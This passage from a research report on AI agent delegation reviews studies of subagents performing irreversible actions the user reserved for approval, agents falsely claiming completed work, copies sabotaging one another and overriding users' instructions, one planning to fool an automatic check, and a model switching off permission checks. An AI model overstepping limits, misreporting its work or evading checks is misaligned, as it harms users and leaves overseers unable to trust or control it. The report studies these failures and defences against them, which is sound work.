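Cloudflare's stop command also stops the subagent's own subagents. But the subagent starts again the next time its parent calls it, so the manager may need to stop the parent too. In Claude Code, a subagent that the user has stopped doesn't resume when the orchestrator sends it a message. Anthropic's documentation explains how to stop a subagent but not what happens to any subagents it has started. In some Agent SDK configurations, a subagent can finish before the ones it started, which then report to the main conversation. So a developer can't assume that the subagents below a subagent have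 ended just because it has.

### An audit of four frameworks

A company that builds its own agents usually starts from a framework, a set of ready-made software parts. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, asked how well such frameworks would contain an agent if an attacker controlled everything its model wrote. They set eight requirements for a system: trace all authority to a human grant, only narrow that authority at each hand-off, tie credentials to the agent that holds them, make credentials expire soon, replace keys regularly, carry out revocations promptly, keep a log that reveals tampering, and make its decisions outside the model.

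LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three frameworks for building teams of agents, met none of these requirements by default. The fourth entry in the audit, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), is a standard for connecting agents to tools. It fully met one requirement, short-lived credentials, and partly met five. It didn't ensure that authority narrows at a hand-off or that tampering with a log can be detected.

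Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the model. They inspected CrewAI's and AutoGen's code and read MCP's specification. They also rated MCP a second time in a comparison of standards, and the two ratings differ on key replacement, revocation and logs. The LangGraph result is better supported because a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which they cite, reached a similar conclusion. None of the three frameworks is presented as controlling authorization, so a developer can add the missing controls but has to know that they are missing.

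The two researchers then built a broker, a program that stands between agents and their tools. At each hand-off it issues a narrower, short-lived credential that works only for the subagent receiving it. They tested it in 2,000 simulated delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. When the parent passed on its own broad credential, a compromised subagent could perform all 8,100. With the broker, it could perform only the actions its task allowed, an average of 1.5.

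Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the size of this reduction depends on how the simulation was set up. With 100 possible actions and the same tasks, the figures would have been 100 and 1.5. The simulation shows that a subagent's reach needn't grow as a company adds tools, but not how easily a company could define its real tasks that narrowly.

They also claim that the broker stops an attacker from tricking an agent into misusing its legitimate authority. A permission check can do this only if the misuse falls outside the agent's task, so the broker would still let the drafting subagent put a wrong account number in the batch.

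Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They haven't released the broker's code or tested the broker with a live model. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second on a laptop, so speed is unlikely to be a reason to leave such a broker out. Running the broker and deciding what each subagent may do would be a bigger burden for a company.

### What companies switch on

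Documentation shows what a company can configure, but not what companies do configure or whether the controls work as described. Anthropic's usage figures from mid-2026 suggest that available and actual settings can differ widely. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and under the current rules a stricter mode in a subagent's definition would have no effect in those sessions.

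A small mistake can also disable a control without an obvious warning. Claude Code ignores any setting whose name it doesn't recognise, so if a developer misspells the setting that removes tools, the subagent keeps all of them. Developers can use a script, called a hook, to check each tool call before it runs. Anthropic's sample hook blocks commands that change a database, but on macOS and Linux it blocks nothing if the developer forgets to mark the script as executable. Anthropic prints two versions of the script, and the shorter one allows two kinds of command that the longer one blocks.

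ClickHouse silently skips a subagent if somebody has deleted it or the user doesn't have access to it. If that happens to the subagent that checks for anomalies, the payment run could finish without the check and without an error message.

MCP shows a similar difference between a specification and its use. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, Zhou and colleagues examined 7,973 MCP servers on the internet and found that more than 40 per cent offered tools without authentication. Zhou's team also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, on which MCP's authorization rules rely, and found at least one flaw in each.

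A company can find some of these problems with simple tests. Anthropic suggests checking the database hook by asking the subagent to make a change that the hook should block. To test a stop control, the company could give a subagent a long, harmless task that requires it to start another subagent. The company could then press stop and see what keeps running.

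## Experiments on whether a user's limits survive delegation

Most of the controls in agent products are optional. A company that leaves them off relies on its agents to pass on and respect the principal's limits. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use "constraint drift" for the way a limit can lose its force as agents summarise it and hand it on. In one of their examples, a ban on deleting anything outside one folder becomes an instruction to "clean up irrelevant files". They mainly argue that the problem deserves attention. Xu and colleagues call the loss of a user's limits during delegation "authorization drift", and built *MasDrift* to measure how often it happens.

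### The MasDrift experiment

*MasDrift* consists of 600 harmless office tasks in finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales, customer support, healthcare and law. In each task, the user requests some preparation and reserves three to five actions for later approval. The agents have about 11 tools per task, including those for the reserved actions, 99 per cent of which are irreversible. The tasks involve no attacker, so the agents' only incentive to take a reserved action is to finish the job.

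Xu and colleagues gave the tasks to three kinds of team:

- a single agent
- a supervisor tree, in which each supervisor directs two agents, so that trees of one, two and three levels have two, four and eight workers at the bottom
- a peer network of two, four or eight agents, any of which can hand the task to any other

A two-level tree and a four-agent network with specialised roles brought the total to nine structures. Five teams each used a single model: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Plus, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol. In a sixth, Sol led and the much cheaper Nano did the work. The researchers also repeated the multi-agent runs with each of two defences, and they reported 90,000 runs in total. The true number is probably nearer 80,000, because Sol's token totals and percentages fit 200 tasks rather than 600. Sol's results are therefore less precise than the others.

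Fixed rules compare the log of tool calls with a list for each task to determine whether a team completed the required steps and whether it carried out a reserved action. The results from these rules are the most reliable. A language model judges whether a hand-off lost the limit and whether confidential content reached the wrong audience. In a comparison with human labels, this judge missed 10 of 60 lost limits and wrongly reported two. It also reported 50 disclosures, of which 11 were wrong.

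### How a ban disappears

A hand-off can preserve a limit, weaken it or drop it. Three invented messages from the orchestrator to its drafting subagent in the vendor-payment task show the difference. "Prepare the batch, but issue, confirm and post nothing until the manager approves" preserves the limit. "Prepare the batch and mark it for the manager's approval" weakens it, because it mentions approval without forbidding payment. "Process this week's vendor payments" drops it. The limit also counts as weakened if the hand-off treats the approval as already given.

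In one recorded run, a school had asked a clinic for a child's immunisation record, and a nurse was to review the packet before anything went out. The lead agent correctly told both of its team supervisors not to send it. One supervisor then forwarded an empty message to its two workers. One worker inferred that the task was to provide the record to the school and sent it, and the other worker sent it again. The other team, which had received the ban, stopped at the draft. In its final report, the lead agent stated that nothing had been sent.

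In another run, a doctor wanted a consultation note drafted for signature. The lead wrote a brief of about 1,700 characters requesting a note marked for signature, but did not tell the workers to hold it back. Three workers each sent the note to the referring doctor, released it to the patient and filed it in an outside records system.

### More levels, more work and more violations

Supervisor trees completed 97.1 per cent of tasks on average and carried out a reserved action in 11.7 per cent. Peer networks completed 86.1 per cent and did so in 0.7 per cent. The table gives a breakdown, averaged over the five single-model teams. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

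| Structure | Tasks with a reserved action carried out | Tasks completed | Tool calls per task | Reserved actions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% | 85.1% | 6 | 0.7 |
| Eight peers | 0.6% | 85.7% | 10 | 1.2 |
| Tree, one level | 2.7% | 93.9% | 15 | 4.9 |
| Tree, two levels | 11.7% | 98.1% | 33 | 10.6 |
| Tree, three levels | 19.8% | 98.6% | 69 | 11.1 |

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that depth, the number of hand-offs and the number of tool calls rise together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth. The last column suggests that the third level did harm mainly by adding work. Reserved actions made up about the same share of tool calls with two levels and three, but the three-level teams made twice as many calls. Between one level and two, the share doubled, so extra calls can't fully explain the rise in reserved actions.

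The researchers use the eight-peer network to argue that the number of agents isn't the cause, since the network has as many workers as the three-level tree. But they allowed a peer network at most six hand-offs, so at least one of the eight peers never worked. The network made 10 tool calls per task, while the tree made 69, so in practice the network was closer to a single agent than to a large team.

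The instructions also differed. The single agent was told it was responsible for "staying within what the user asked for". Workers in a tree were told to use all relevant tools and finish the whole assignment before reporting back, and each supervisor had to give work to every agent below it. But supervisors also had to include a heading for the user's authorization boundary in every brief, which should have reduced violations. A cleaner experiment would give every structure the same wording and the same number of tool calls.

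The models behind these averages also differed widely. Qwen's violations rose from 0.8 per cent of tasks at one level to 33.5 per cent at three. Sol's rate at three levels was 1 per cent, the same as when it worked alone. Peer networks weren't safer in every respect. With DeepSeek, the judge found that they disclosed confidential content in 9.5 to 18 per cent of tasks, compared with 8 to 12.7 per cent for trees.

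The two-level tree with specialised roles included a compliance worker, whose job was to flag anything that broke the limits. This tree's violation rate was 12.6 per cent, slightly higher than that of the ordinary two-level tree. Adding a compliance subagent therefore may not help, at least if it gets its information through the same chain of briefs as the other subagents.

All the tasks are synthetic and in English. Each team attempted each task once, so a difference of a point or two between two teams means little. The GPT models ran with their reasoning switched off and might behave differently with it on.

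### Whether lost limits explain the violations

For some models, the measurements don't support the explanation that workers overstep because nobody passed the ban on to them. Qwen's three-level teams carried out reserved actions in 33.5 per cent of tasks, but the judge found a lost limit in only 1.3 per cent. In at least 32 per cent of tasks, a team overstepped although the judge found no lost limit. Either the judge missed far more losses than it did in the comparison with human labels, or workers ignored bans they had received. The paper's separate count of where losses occurred lists 733 for Qwen, but its main results imply about 55, so some of the data on lost limits must be wrong.

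Sol showed the opposite pattern. Its teams lost the limit in 44.7 per cent of multi-agent runs but violated it in only 0.6 per cent, because its workers usually held back even when the limit was lost.

With Sol in the lead and Nano doing the work, violations rose to 12.5 per cent across all the multi-agent structures. In supervisor trees alone, the rate was 24.9 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for Sol throughout and 9.4 per cent for Nano throughout. The mixed team was therefore less safe than a team made up entirely of its weaker model. Nano on its own rarely lost the limit when it wrote the briefs. Sol often did, and Nano then acted on a brief that no longer contained the ban. (In experiments with an attacker, Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, found that a strong lead with weaker subagents was about as safe as the subagents.)

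Companies have a financial reason to build this kind of team, because a cheap model does most of the work. Testing Sol and Nano separately would not have predicted the result.

### Two ways to check a pending action

Xu and colleagues tested two defences. Both start with a separate model that reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a rule for each tool. The rule defines what the tool may be used on and whether the agents may use it now, only after approval, or never. For the vendor payments, the model allowed the five preparation tools immediately, required approval for the four reserved actions, and prohibited two irrelevant tools, including one for reading team announcements.

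Before each tool call, the system rates whether the call fits the tool's permitted use (yes, unclear or no) and determines when it may run (now, after approval or never). It then applies the stricter of the two answers. A payment that fits the batch still waits for approval, because its stage is "after approval".

The first defence keeps this policy outside the team and checks every call against it, however many hand-offs came before. The second passes the policy down the chain. At each hand-off, a model writes a narrower version for the receiving agent. Ordinary code prevents the model from widening the policy, which is the attenuation rule in the formal proposals. The table gives the results as percentages of tasks, averaged over the eight multi-agent structures.

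| Team | Violations: no defence | Original-request check | Chain-carried policy | Completed: no defence | Original-request check | Chain-carried policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.5 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 94.0 | 94.7 | 87.5 |
| Qwen | 8.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 94.9 | 93.0 | 65.6 |
| Nano | 5.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 90.1 | 91.2 | 85.1 |
| Gemini | 7.2 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 84.5 | 80.4 | 73.1 |
| Sol | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
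| Sol with Nano | 12.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 89.7 | 57.9 |

The chain-carried policy almost eliminated violations, but it blocked up to 54.5 per cent of the calls the tasks required. The original-request check blocked at most 3.5 per cent of them.

Most of the violations that remained under the original-request check were actions the system had stopped to ask permission for, and a stand-in for the user had approved every request. When the researchers rescored the runs as if the user had refused every request, violations fell to 0.1 per cent or less, while completion fell by 5.8 points for Sol and by about one point or less for the others. Results with a real user would fall between these two sets, perhaps closer to those with the stand-in, given that Claude Code's users approve nearly all requests.

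The agents in the defended runs also had the policy added to their instructions, which may be why Sol's measured loss of the limit fell from 44.7 to 1.1 per cent under the original-request check. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of blocking calls from that of reminding agents what the user had said.

### Why the chain-carried policy blocked so much

The model that narrows the policy at a hand-off receives the inherited policy, the subtask and the receiving agent's role, but not the user's request. It therefore has to predict which tools the agents further down will need. If it withholds a permission they need, those agents can't restore it. Any rule the model omits or garbles automatically becomes stricter.

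Branches make this worse because the stricter rule for each tool applies when two branches join. Suppose the purchase-order branch may read purchase orders but not draft, while the drafting branch may draft but not read purchase orders. After they join, the combined policy allows neither.

These results count against this implementation more than against attenuation in general. The code did prevent hand-offs from widening authority. The problems arose because a model had to decide how far to narrow authority during the run without seeing the user's request. In Muruaga's design, the company sets each role's permissions beforehand. A role can still be too narrow, but the company can correct it once for all later runs. Xu and colleagues didn't test fixed roles, or a version of their defence in which the narrowing model could read the original request.

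A company could also combine the two approaches. Fixed roles would limit what each subagent can reach, and checking each action against the manager's request would determine whether the subagent may take it now.

Overblocking can harm the user as well as leave a task unfinished. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that pays a holding deposit on a flat and then delegates the paperwork to the letting agency's agent. That agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric ID, and a security monitor halts the process. The data is safe, but the user loses the deposit without getting to decide which mattered more.

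A failed step also wastes work if the orchestrator doesn't learn about it. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a subagent couldn't open a World Bank page because the site bars automated visitors. The subagent didn't report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same obstacle.

### Removing a limit and putting it back

No other team seems to have repeated the *MasDrift* experiment. Several studies from 2026 test the explanation behind it more directly, by comparing what agents do when they can see the limit with what they do when they can't.

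Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, set up 1,296 cases in which a reviewing agent had correctly found a reason not to act, such as a missing security approval. A model then wrote a hand-off, and an executing agent that couldn't see the full policy chose what to do. When the hand-off deferred the problem to somebody else, the limit lost its force in 76.7 per cent of cases, and the executing agent chose the forbidden action in 60.8 per cent. Repeated summarising damaged more hand-offs (97.2 per cent) but led to fewer forbidden actions (31.9 per cent). As in *MasDrift*, a damaged hand-off didn't reliably predict a violation.

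The researchers then repaired a set of damaged hand-offs. Restoring the full description of the problem reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2 per cent to zero. In a related test, adding only an explicit stop label reduced the rate from 81.2 per cent to zero, while adding only the unmet requirement left it at 73.4 per cent. For the finance manager, this suggests that "do not pay" should appear in every brief, because "approval pending" may not be enough.

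These percentages don't show how often ordinary hand-offs fail, because Sun and colleagues designed the hand-offs to put pressure on the limit and instructed the executing agent not to treat a mere caveat as an obstacle.

A limit can also disappear within a single agent. When an agent's context window fills up, many systems replace its history with a summary, a process called compaction. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately left the limits out of such summaries. If a forbidden action was available, agents took it in 55 per cent of runs in the main experiment and 62 per cent in ten further areas of work. Restoring the limits in those ten areas reduced the rate to zero. In *Governance Decay* (2026), models wrote the summaries themselves. Of the 315 summaries that dropped the limit, 38 per cent led to a violation, compared with none of the 90 that kept it.

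In all three studies, agents that could plainly see a limit almost never broke it. This is hard to reconcile with the many *MasDrift* violations in which the judge considered the limit intact. The judge probably missed many cases where the limit had been lost, though the instruction to use all relevant tools may also have led workers to break bans they could see.

### How often limits get lost

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), the user gave agents three rules to follow during long tasks. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, so about a third of the rules survived ten compactions. Less than 2 per cent would have survived if each compaction had independently lost a third of the remaining rules, as in the simplest version of Williamson's multiplying losses. Some rules therefore seem to be much more durable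 than others, and the first compaction causes a large share of the losses.

*MasDrift* supports the same conclusion, as 88 per cent of the losses it located occurred at the first hand-off. But three quarters of those losses came from the two teams that Sol led, so the figure mostly reflects how Sol writes a brief.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) reports how often an ordinary technical detail was lost in delegation. In 29 of 292 software builds, or 9.9 per cent, the orchestrator had the name of a required data field but never passed it to the coding subagent. This is a lower bound, because the count excludes details that reached the subagent after it had written the code.

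Strong models can pass information on intact when that is their only job. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) tested models instructed to relay a message faithfully through several hand-offs. The strong models showed no cumulative loss, but a weak one did, and errors that entered its messages survived in 83 to 100 per cent of chains. Sol's losses in *MasDrift* therefore probably come from rewriting a request as a plan, which involves deciding what to leave out. A harness could avoid the problem by attaching the manager's exact words to every task description.

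Another option is to have a separate agent write the handover note. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports that all six models tested lost knowledge when one agent briefed its successor, but that a note written by an agent with access to the full record recovered most of what was lost.

### Single agents and unstated limits

The single agents in *MasDrift* carried out reserved actions in at most 1 per cent of tasks. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the most capable single agents overstepped in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. Neither result involved an attacker.

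The two studies measured different things. Cao and colleagues built 648 tasks with a tempting shortcut and kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took the shortcut. Many of the limits in these tasks are unstated professional norms, and the most common violation was collecting too much data. For example, an agent that only had to draft a follow-up email also searched a manager's mailbox. *MasDrift* counts only the banned actions listed for each task, so it would not have counted that search. Its low violation rate for single agents applies to explicit bans on particular actions and is weak evidence of whether an agent stays within unwritten limits.

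Cao and colleagues tested a setup that separates planning from execution, though they didn't test subagents. For one Qwen model, violations fell from 61 to 8 per cent of runs. But among the runs that stayed within the limits, the share that completed the task fell from 94 to 23 per cent. Much of the apparent gain in safety may therefore have come from agents that did too little work to exceed the limits.

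## Experiments on whether reports from subagents can be trusted

The finance manager relies mainly on the orchestrator's final message to learn how the payment run went. That message may be false because a subagent claimed work it hadn't done, because the orchestrator believed the wrong subagent, or because the agents settled a problem among themselves and didn't mention it. Researchers tested all three possibilities in 2026, but mostly with single agents or groups of equals, so many of their numbers apply only indirectly to an orchestrator and its subagents.

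### Claims of work that nobody did

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents report work they haven't done by comparing their final reports with the record of tool calls. The researchers gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or turning a software team's backlog into a plan. All the files fit in each model's context window, and the prompt asked the agent to explain what its review had covered. A file counted as covered if any tool result, including a subagent's, contained even one line unique to that file.

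Even by that lenient standard, 774 of the 1,140 reviews (67.9 per cent) were incomplete. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, and the table shows how many each group of reviews missed.

| Review and report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and the report admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, and the report didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
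| Incomplete, but the report claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Misleading reports accompanied 80.4 per cent of the incomplete reviews. The rate ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew there was more to check.

Smyth and colleagues chose demanding jobs, with evidence spread across large sets of files, partly because agents didn't reliably overclaim on simpler ones. These rates are therefore probably too high for everyday work. For evidence from everyday work, they cite a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 per cent of the episodes of misaligned behaviour (not of all sessions).

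An agent can also attempt a task, fail, and report success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed customer-service tasks by eight model families, using the final state of the database to determine what had happened. One agent told a customer that a $686 refund was on its way to her card when the database contained no such refund. Agents falsely claimed success in 45 per cent of failed airline tasks and 47 per cent of failed retail tasks, but in only 3 per cent of failed telephone support tasks. Advani suspects that the support figure was lower because the simulated customer could check the result herself, but wants more settings of this kind before drawing a firm conclusion.

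Some false reports describe steps that all took place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) identified 235 claims that overstated success. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to the wrong copy of the project, so the proposed change the user cared about was not updated. In 56 of the claims, the agent had inferred from an intermediate result, such as a program that compiled, that a feature worked.

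Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is part of the cause. If a grader sees only the final report, it may score a confident claim of completion above an honest admission that part of the work is missing. They didn't test this, but they note that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the reader in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews in this experiment.

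### When an orchestrator repeats a claim

Smyth and colleagues also tested delegation directly in another 1,200 runs of six Claude and GPT models, half requiring subagents and half forbidding them. With subagents, more reviews covered every file. But among the delegated reviews that were still incomplete, 83 to 100 per cent misled the reader, depending on the model. This rate was higher with subagents than without them for the Claude models, and close to 100 per cent either way for the GPT models.

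Explicit false claims of a complete review became less common overall with delegation. Subagents also completed many of the reviews, and the ones they left incomplete may have been the hardest. These results therefore do not show that delegation makes agents less honest. A principal who requires subagents may receive fewer false reports, but she should expect even less warning when part of the work is missing.

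An orchestrator can also make a false claim in good faith. A single agent that claims to have read a file it never opened contradicts its own record. An orchestrator normally doesn't see which files its subagents opened, so when it makes the same claim, it may only be repeating what a subagent told it. Training orchestrators to report honestly wouldn't fix this. The harness would have to give the orchestrator, or preferably the principal, a list of the files each subagent opened.

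Developers have started to mention the problem in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the alignment chapter with internal records. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft left out how Opus 5 behaves as an orchestrator. Internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5 can pass subagents' claims on to users without verifying them. Anthropic printed the criticism, called it broadly reasonable and promised to analyse subagents in future, but didn't report how often this happens.

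Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. It also reports that the model launched subagents with permission checks switched off, though this and similar workarounds occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. A company that runs millions of agents could still see hundreds of cases.

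### Whom an orchestrator believes

Even if most subagents report accurately, the orchestrator has to decide what to do when their reports conflict. In August 2026, Anthropic tested how well Claude models detect an unreliable source. A listening agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It relied on four scouts, all scripts, not models. Each scout reported part of the truth, but one lied at a fixed rate. Their reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what honest scouts had reported. Nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

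As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. The result is encouraging for newer models, but it depends on overlap between the subagents' reports. In the payment run, only one subagent reads the receiving records, so the other subagents' reports would not contradict a false report about them. The company could assign some bills to two subagents, though this would use more tokens.

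A second experiment rewarded agents for listening to a lone dissenter. Groups of four agents chose between two options, for instance when hiring someone or buying a property. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew facts the others didn't, which could reveal the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority voted for the better option in about 85 per cent of episodes with Mythos 5 groups and in 17 to 36 per cent with groups of other models. Four agents voting independently at random would reach that majority 31 per cent of the time, counting ties as failures, so for most models the discussion helped little or not at all. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

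An agent that trusted the majority would do well with the scouts but badly in these discussions. Anthropic concludes that making models uniformly more sceptical or more trusting would fix one problem and worsen the other. For the payment run, it probably helps if the anomaly subagent reports a suspicious bill in writing before it sees the other agents' views.

Information about a subagent's identity may also sway an orchestrator. Harnesses often display which model a subagent runs on, how powerful it is and whether it belongs to the orchestrator's model family. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators four subagents, one of which pursued a risky goal while the other three served the user. The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9 per cent of tasks when the display showed the true families and in 74.6 per cent when it reversed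 them. In the paper's worked examples, the mix of models changed along with the label, so the label may not account for the whole difference.

When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on that response in an average of 72 per cent of cases across 16 systems. Mao and colleagues count only 760 runs, fewer than 3 per cent of their 27,826, in which a risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. More often, the orchestrator received no contradiction. Even when it consulted all four subagents, it received no evidence against any response in 48.8 per cent of tasks.

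The risk still spread in 13.4 per cent of tasks when a correction arrived before the first action, compared with 56.5 per cent when it arrived afterwards.

Mao and colleagues also tried three defences with one model, Minimax-M3, in three harnesses:

- Hiding the labels helped most consistently.
- Proving that the labels were genuine slightly increased the final harm in all three harnesses, though in one of them the increase was only 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. A proven label is more credible, but the subagent behind it is no safer.
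- Requiring a check before any action improved six of eight measures in two harnesses and worsened six in OpenClaw. OpenClaw often failed to return the other subagents' answers, so the orchestrator had little to check against.

A company still needs verified identities for audits, but it can record them in the log and leave them out of the orchestrator's input.

### Problems that agents settle among themselves

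A report can be accurate about the result and still leave out a decision that the principal should have made. Anthropic studied this by instructing three copies of one model to move the same Python program to a different language each. The copies didn't know about each other at first. Over four hours, they concluded that somebody was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling each other's accounts.

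Anthropic ran this 120 times per model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, which meant only that all the agents had agreed on a resolution. The figure therefore doesn't show how often a person learned of the conflict. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene, but by then they had done damage that they had to clean up. Anthropic doesn't report how often they asked.

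In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language made the program fastest, and the losing agents abandoned their own users' instructions. A user who had asked for TypeScript would have received Rust under a rule she never approved. The rule wasn't neutral either, because the agent working in Rust had looked for a criterion that the others would accept and that would probably favor Rust.

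These agents were equals, and an orchestrator might have noticed the conflicting instructions before anyone started work. But giving one agent a title doesn't seem to be enough. In the experiment where groups of agents built a computer game, Anthropic tried naming one agent chief executive and telling the others to take assignments from it. This made little difference, and the games were bad either way. The experiment is weak evidence about real orchestrators, though, because Anthropic created the chief executive by changing the prompt, while an orchestrator in a product also has tools for starting and stopping its subagents.

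### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Companies often add a checking agent that runs on the same model as the agents it checks. Anthropic's experiments give reason to doubt how much such a checker adds. When 30 copies of one model started work on the game at the same time, 18 named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive. More than half built either a compiler or a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images), and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another.

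In a simulated market, agents matched one another's prices to the penny even without a private channel.

Choosing the same branch name isn't a mistake, so this evidence is indirect. Copies with different instructions and different information will also behave less alike. Several studies have looked at errors more directly:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more strongly correlated if the models came from one developer or shared an architecture. They were also more strongly correlated among accurate models, which suggests that the problem could get worse as models improve.
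- In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the findings of two reviews overlapped by 52.2 per cent when one model did both, and by 37 to 46 per cent when two different models did them. The paper presents this as a description and not as a test of whether errors are correlated.
- In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models that judged other models' answers shared about as many errors with judges from other providers as with judges from their own.
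- Mao and colleagues found that the orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24 per cent of tasks after a correction from its own model family, but in only 3.3 per cent after a correction from another family.

The last result measures whether the orchestrator accepted a correction, not whether the reviewer found the error, so it supports using a reviewer on another model less strongly than it seems to. The evidence on whether a different model finds more errors is mixed, but it probably helps somewhat, and changing the model is easy. The company shouldn't multiply the two models' error rates together as if their errors were independent.

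### Finding the agent and the step at fault

When a run fails, an auditor wants to know which agent caused the failure and at which step. Suppose a helper misreads a bank account number at step 12, the drafting subagent copies the wrong number into the batch at step 15, and the orchestrator passes the batch on at step 20. Researchers call step 12 the decisive step because it contains the earliest error that caused the failure. A failure attribution method tries to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step from the trace. Its agent-level accuracy is the share of failed runs in which it identifies the right agent, and its step-level accuracy is the share in which it identifies the right step.

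The usual test is Who&When, from 2025. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports that human experts agreed on the cause of failure in 184 runs, 126 from automatically designed teams and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-built system. The agents ran on GPT-4o, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), so their mistakes may not resemble those of current models. In early results, language models were near random at identifying the step that caused the failure, according to *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

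Methods have improved since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces how an error spreads from step to step and claims the best step-level accuracy on both parts of Who&When. It also reports that every method remains much worse at finding the step than at finding the agent. In one of its comparisons, direct screening by a language model found the right agent in 31 of the 58 runs on the hand-built system (53.45 per cent) and the right step in 11 (18.97 per cent). A single run changes these scores by 1.7 points, so small differences between methods on this part of the test mean little.

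Newer tests are larger and more realistic, but their scores can't be compared directly. Who&When Pro, described in *ReCast* (2026), contains 12,326 failed runs. Its makers started with successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only those that then failed. They therefore know the cause of each failure for certain, but real failures may have messier causes. *BLADE* (2026) tests methods without showing them the correct answer to the task, which is closer to an auditor's position.

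*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* objects that a failure can have several legitimate explanations, and that benchmarks with a single right answer count the others as mistakes. In the bank account example, one could blame the helper for misreading the number or the drafting subagent for not comparing it with the vendor's file. Either answer is useful for preventing a repeat. But to decide which vendor pays for the loss, the company needs one answer, and it shouldn't get that answer from a method that usually identifies the wrong step.

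### Checks that don't depend on the report

Attribution starts only after somebody notices that a run failed, and a false report of success hides the failure. Advani tested whether another language model could catch these false reports by reading the trace and judging whether the task succeeded, using five models and several sets of instructions. Advani measured how often a judge gave a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as proof that the task was complete.

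A simple statistical program based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on new tasks. For the same number of flagged runs, such programs found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may well do better. The program also needs past runs whose real outcomes are known, so a company can't use it until it has some.

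Testing the outcome itself is more reliable where that is possible, as with payments, which can be checked against the bank's record. But the test has to cover what the principal wants. The coding agent that pushed its work to the wrong place had passed all 225 of its tests. The agents also must not be able to influence the test. In the experiment with conflicting instructions, one agent planned to have its program identify itself to an automatic check as a rival's version.

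The company needs the original trace to learn whether the anomaly subagent opened all 31 bills. Smyth and colleagues compared the files in the tool results with the files in the assignment. This check requires no judgement by a model, so a company could run it on every subagent. It can detect that a subagent skipped files, but not that it worked carelessly. Agents that had covered every file still missed about a third of the planted defects, and 17.8 per cent of these agents had read less than half of the lines.

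Somebody has to read traces to judge the quality of the work, and nobody can read all of them. If a fraction p of runs contains a certain problem and the reader recognises it whenever she sees it, a random sample of n traces reveals at least one case with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

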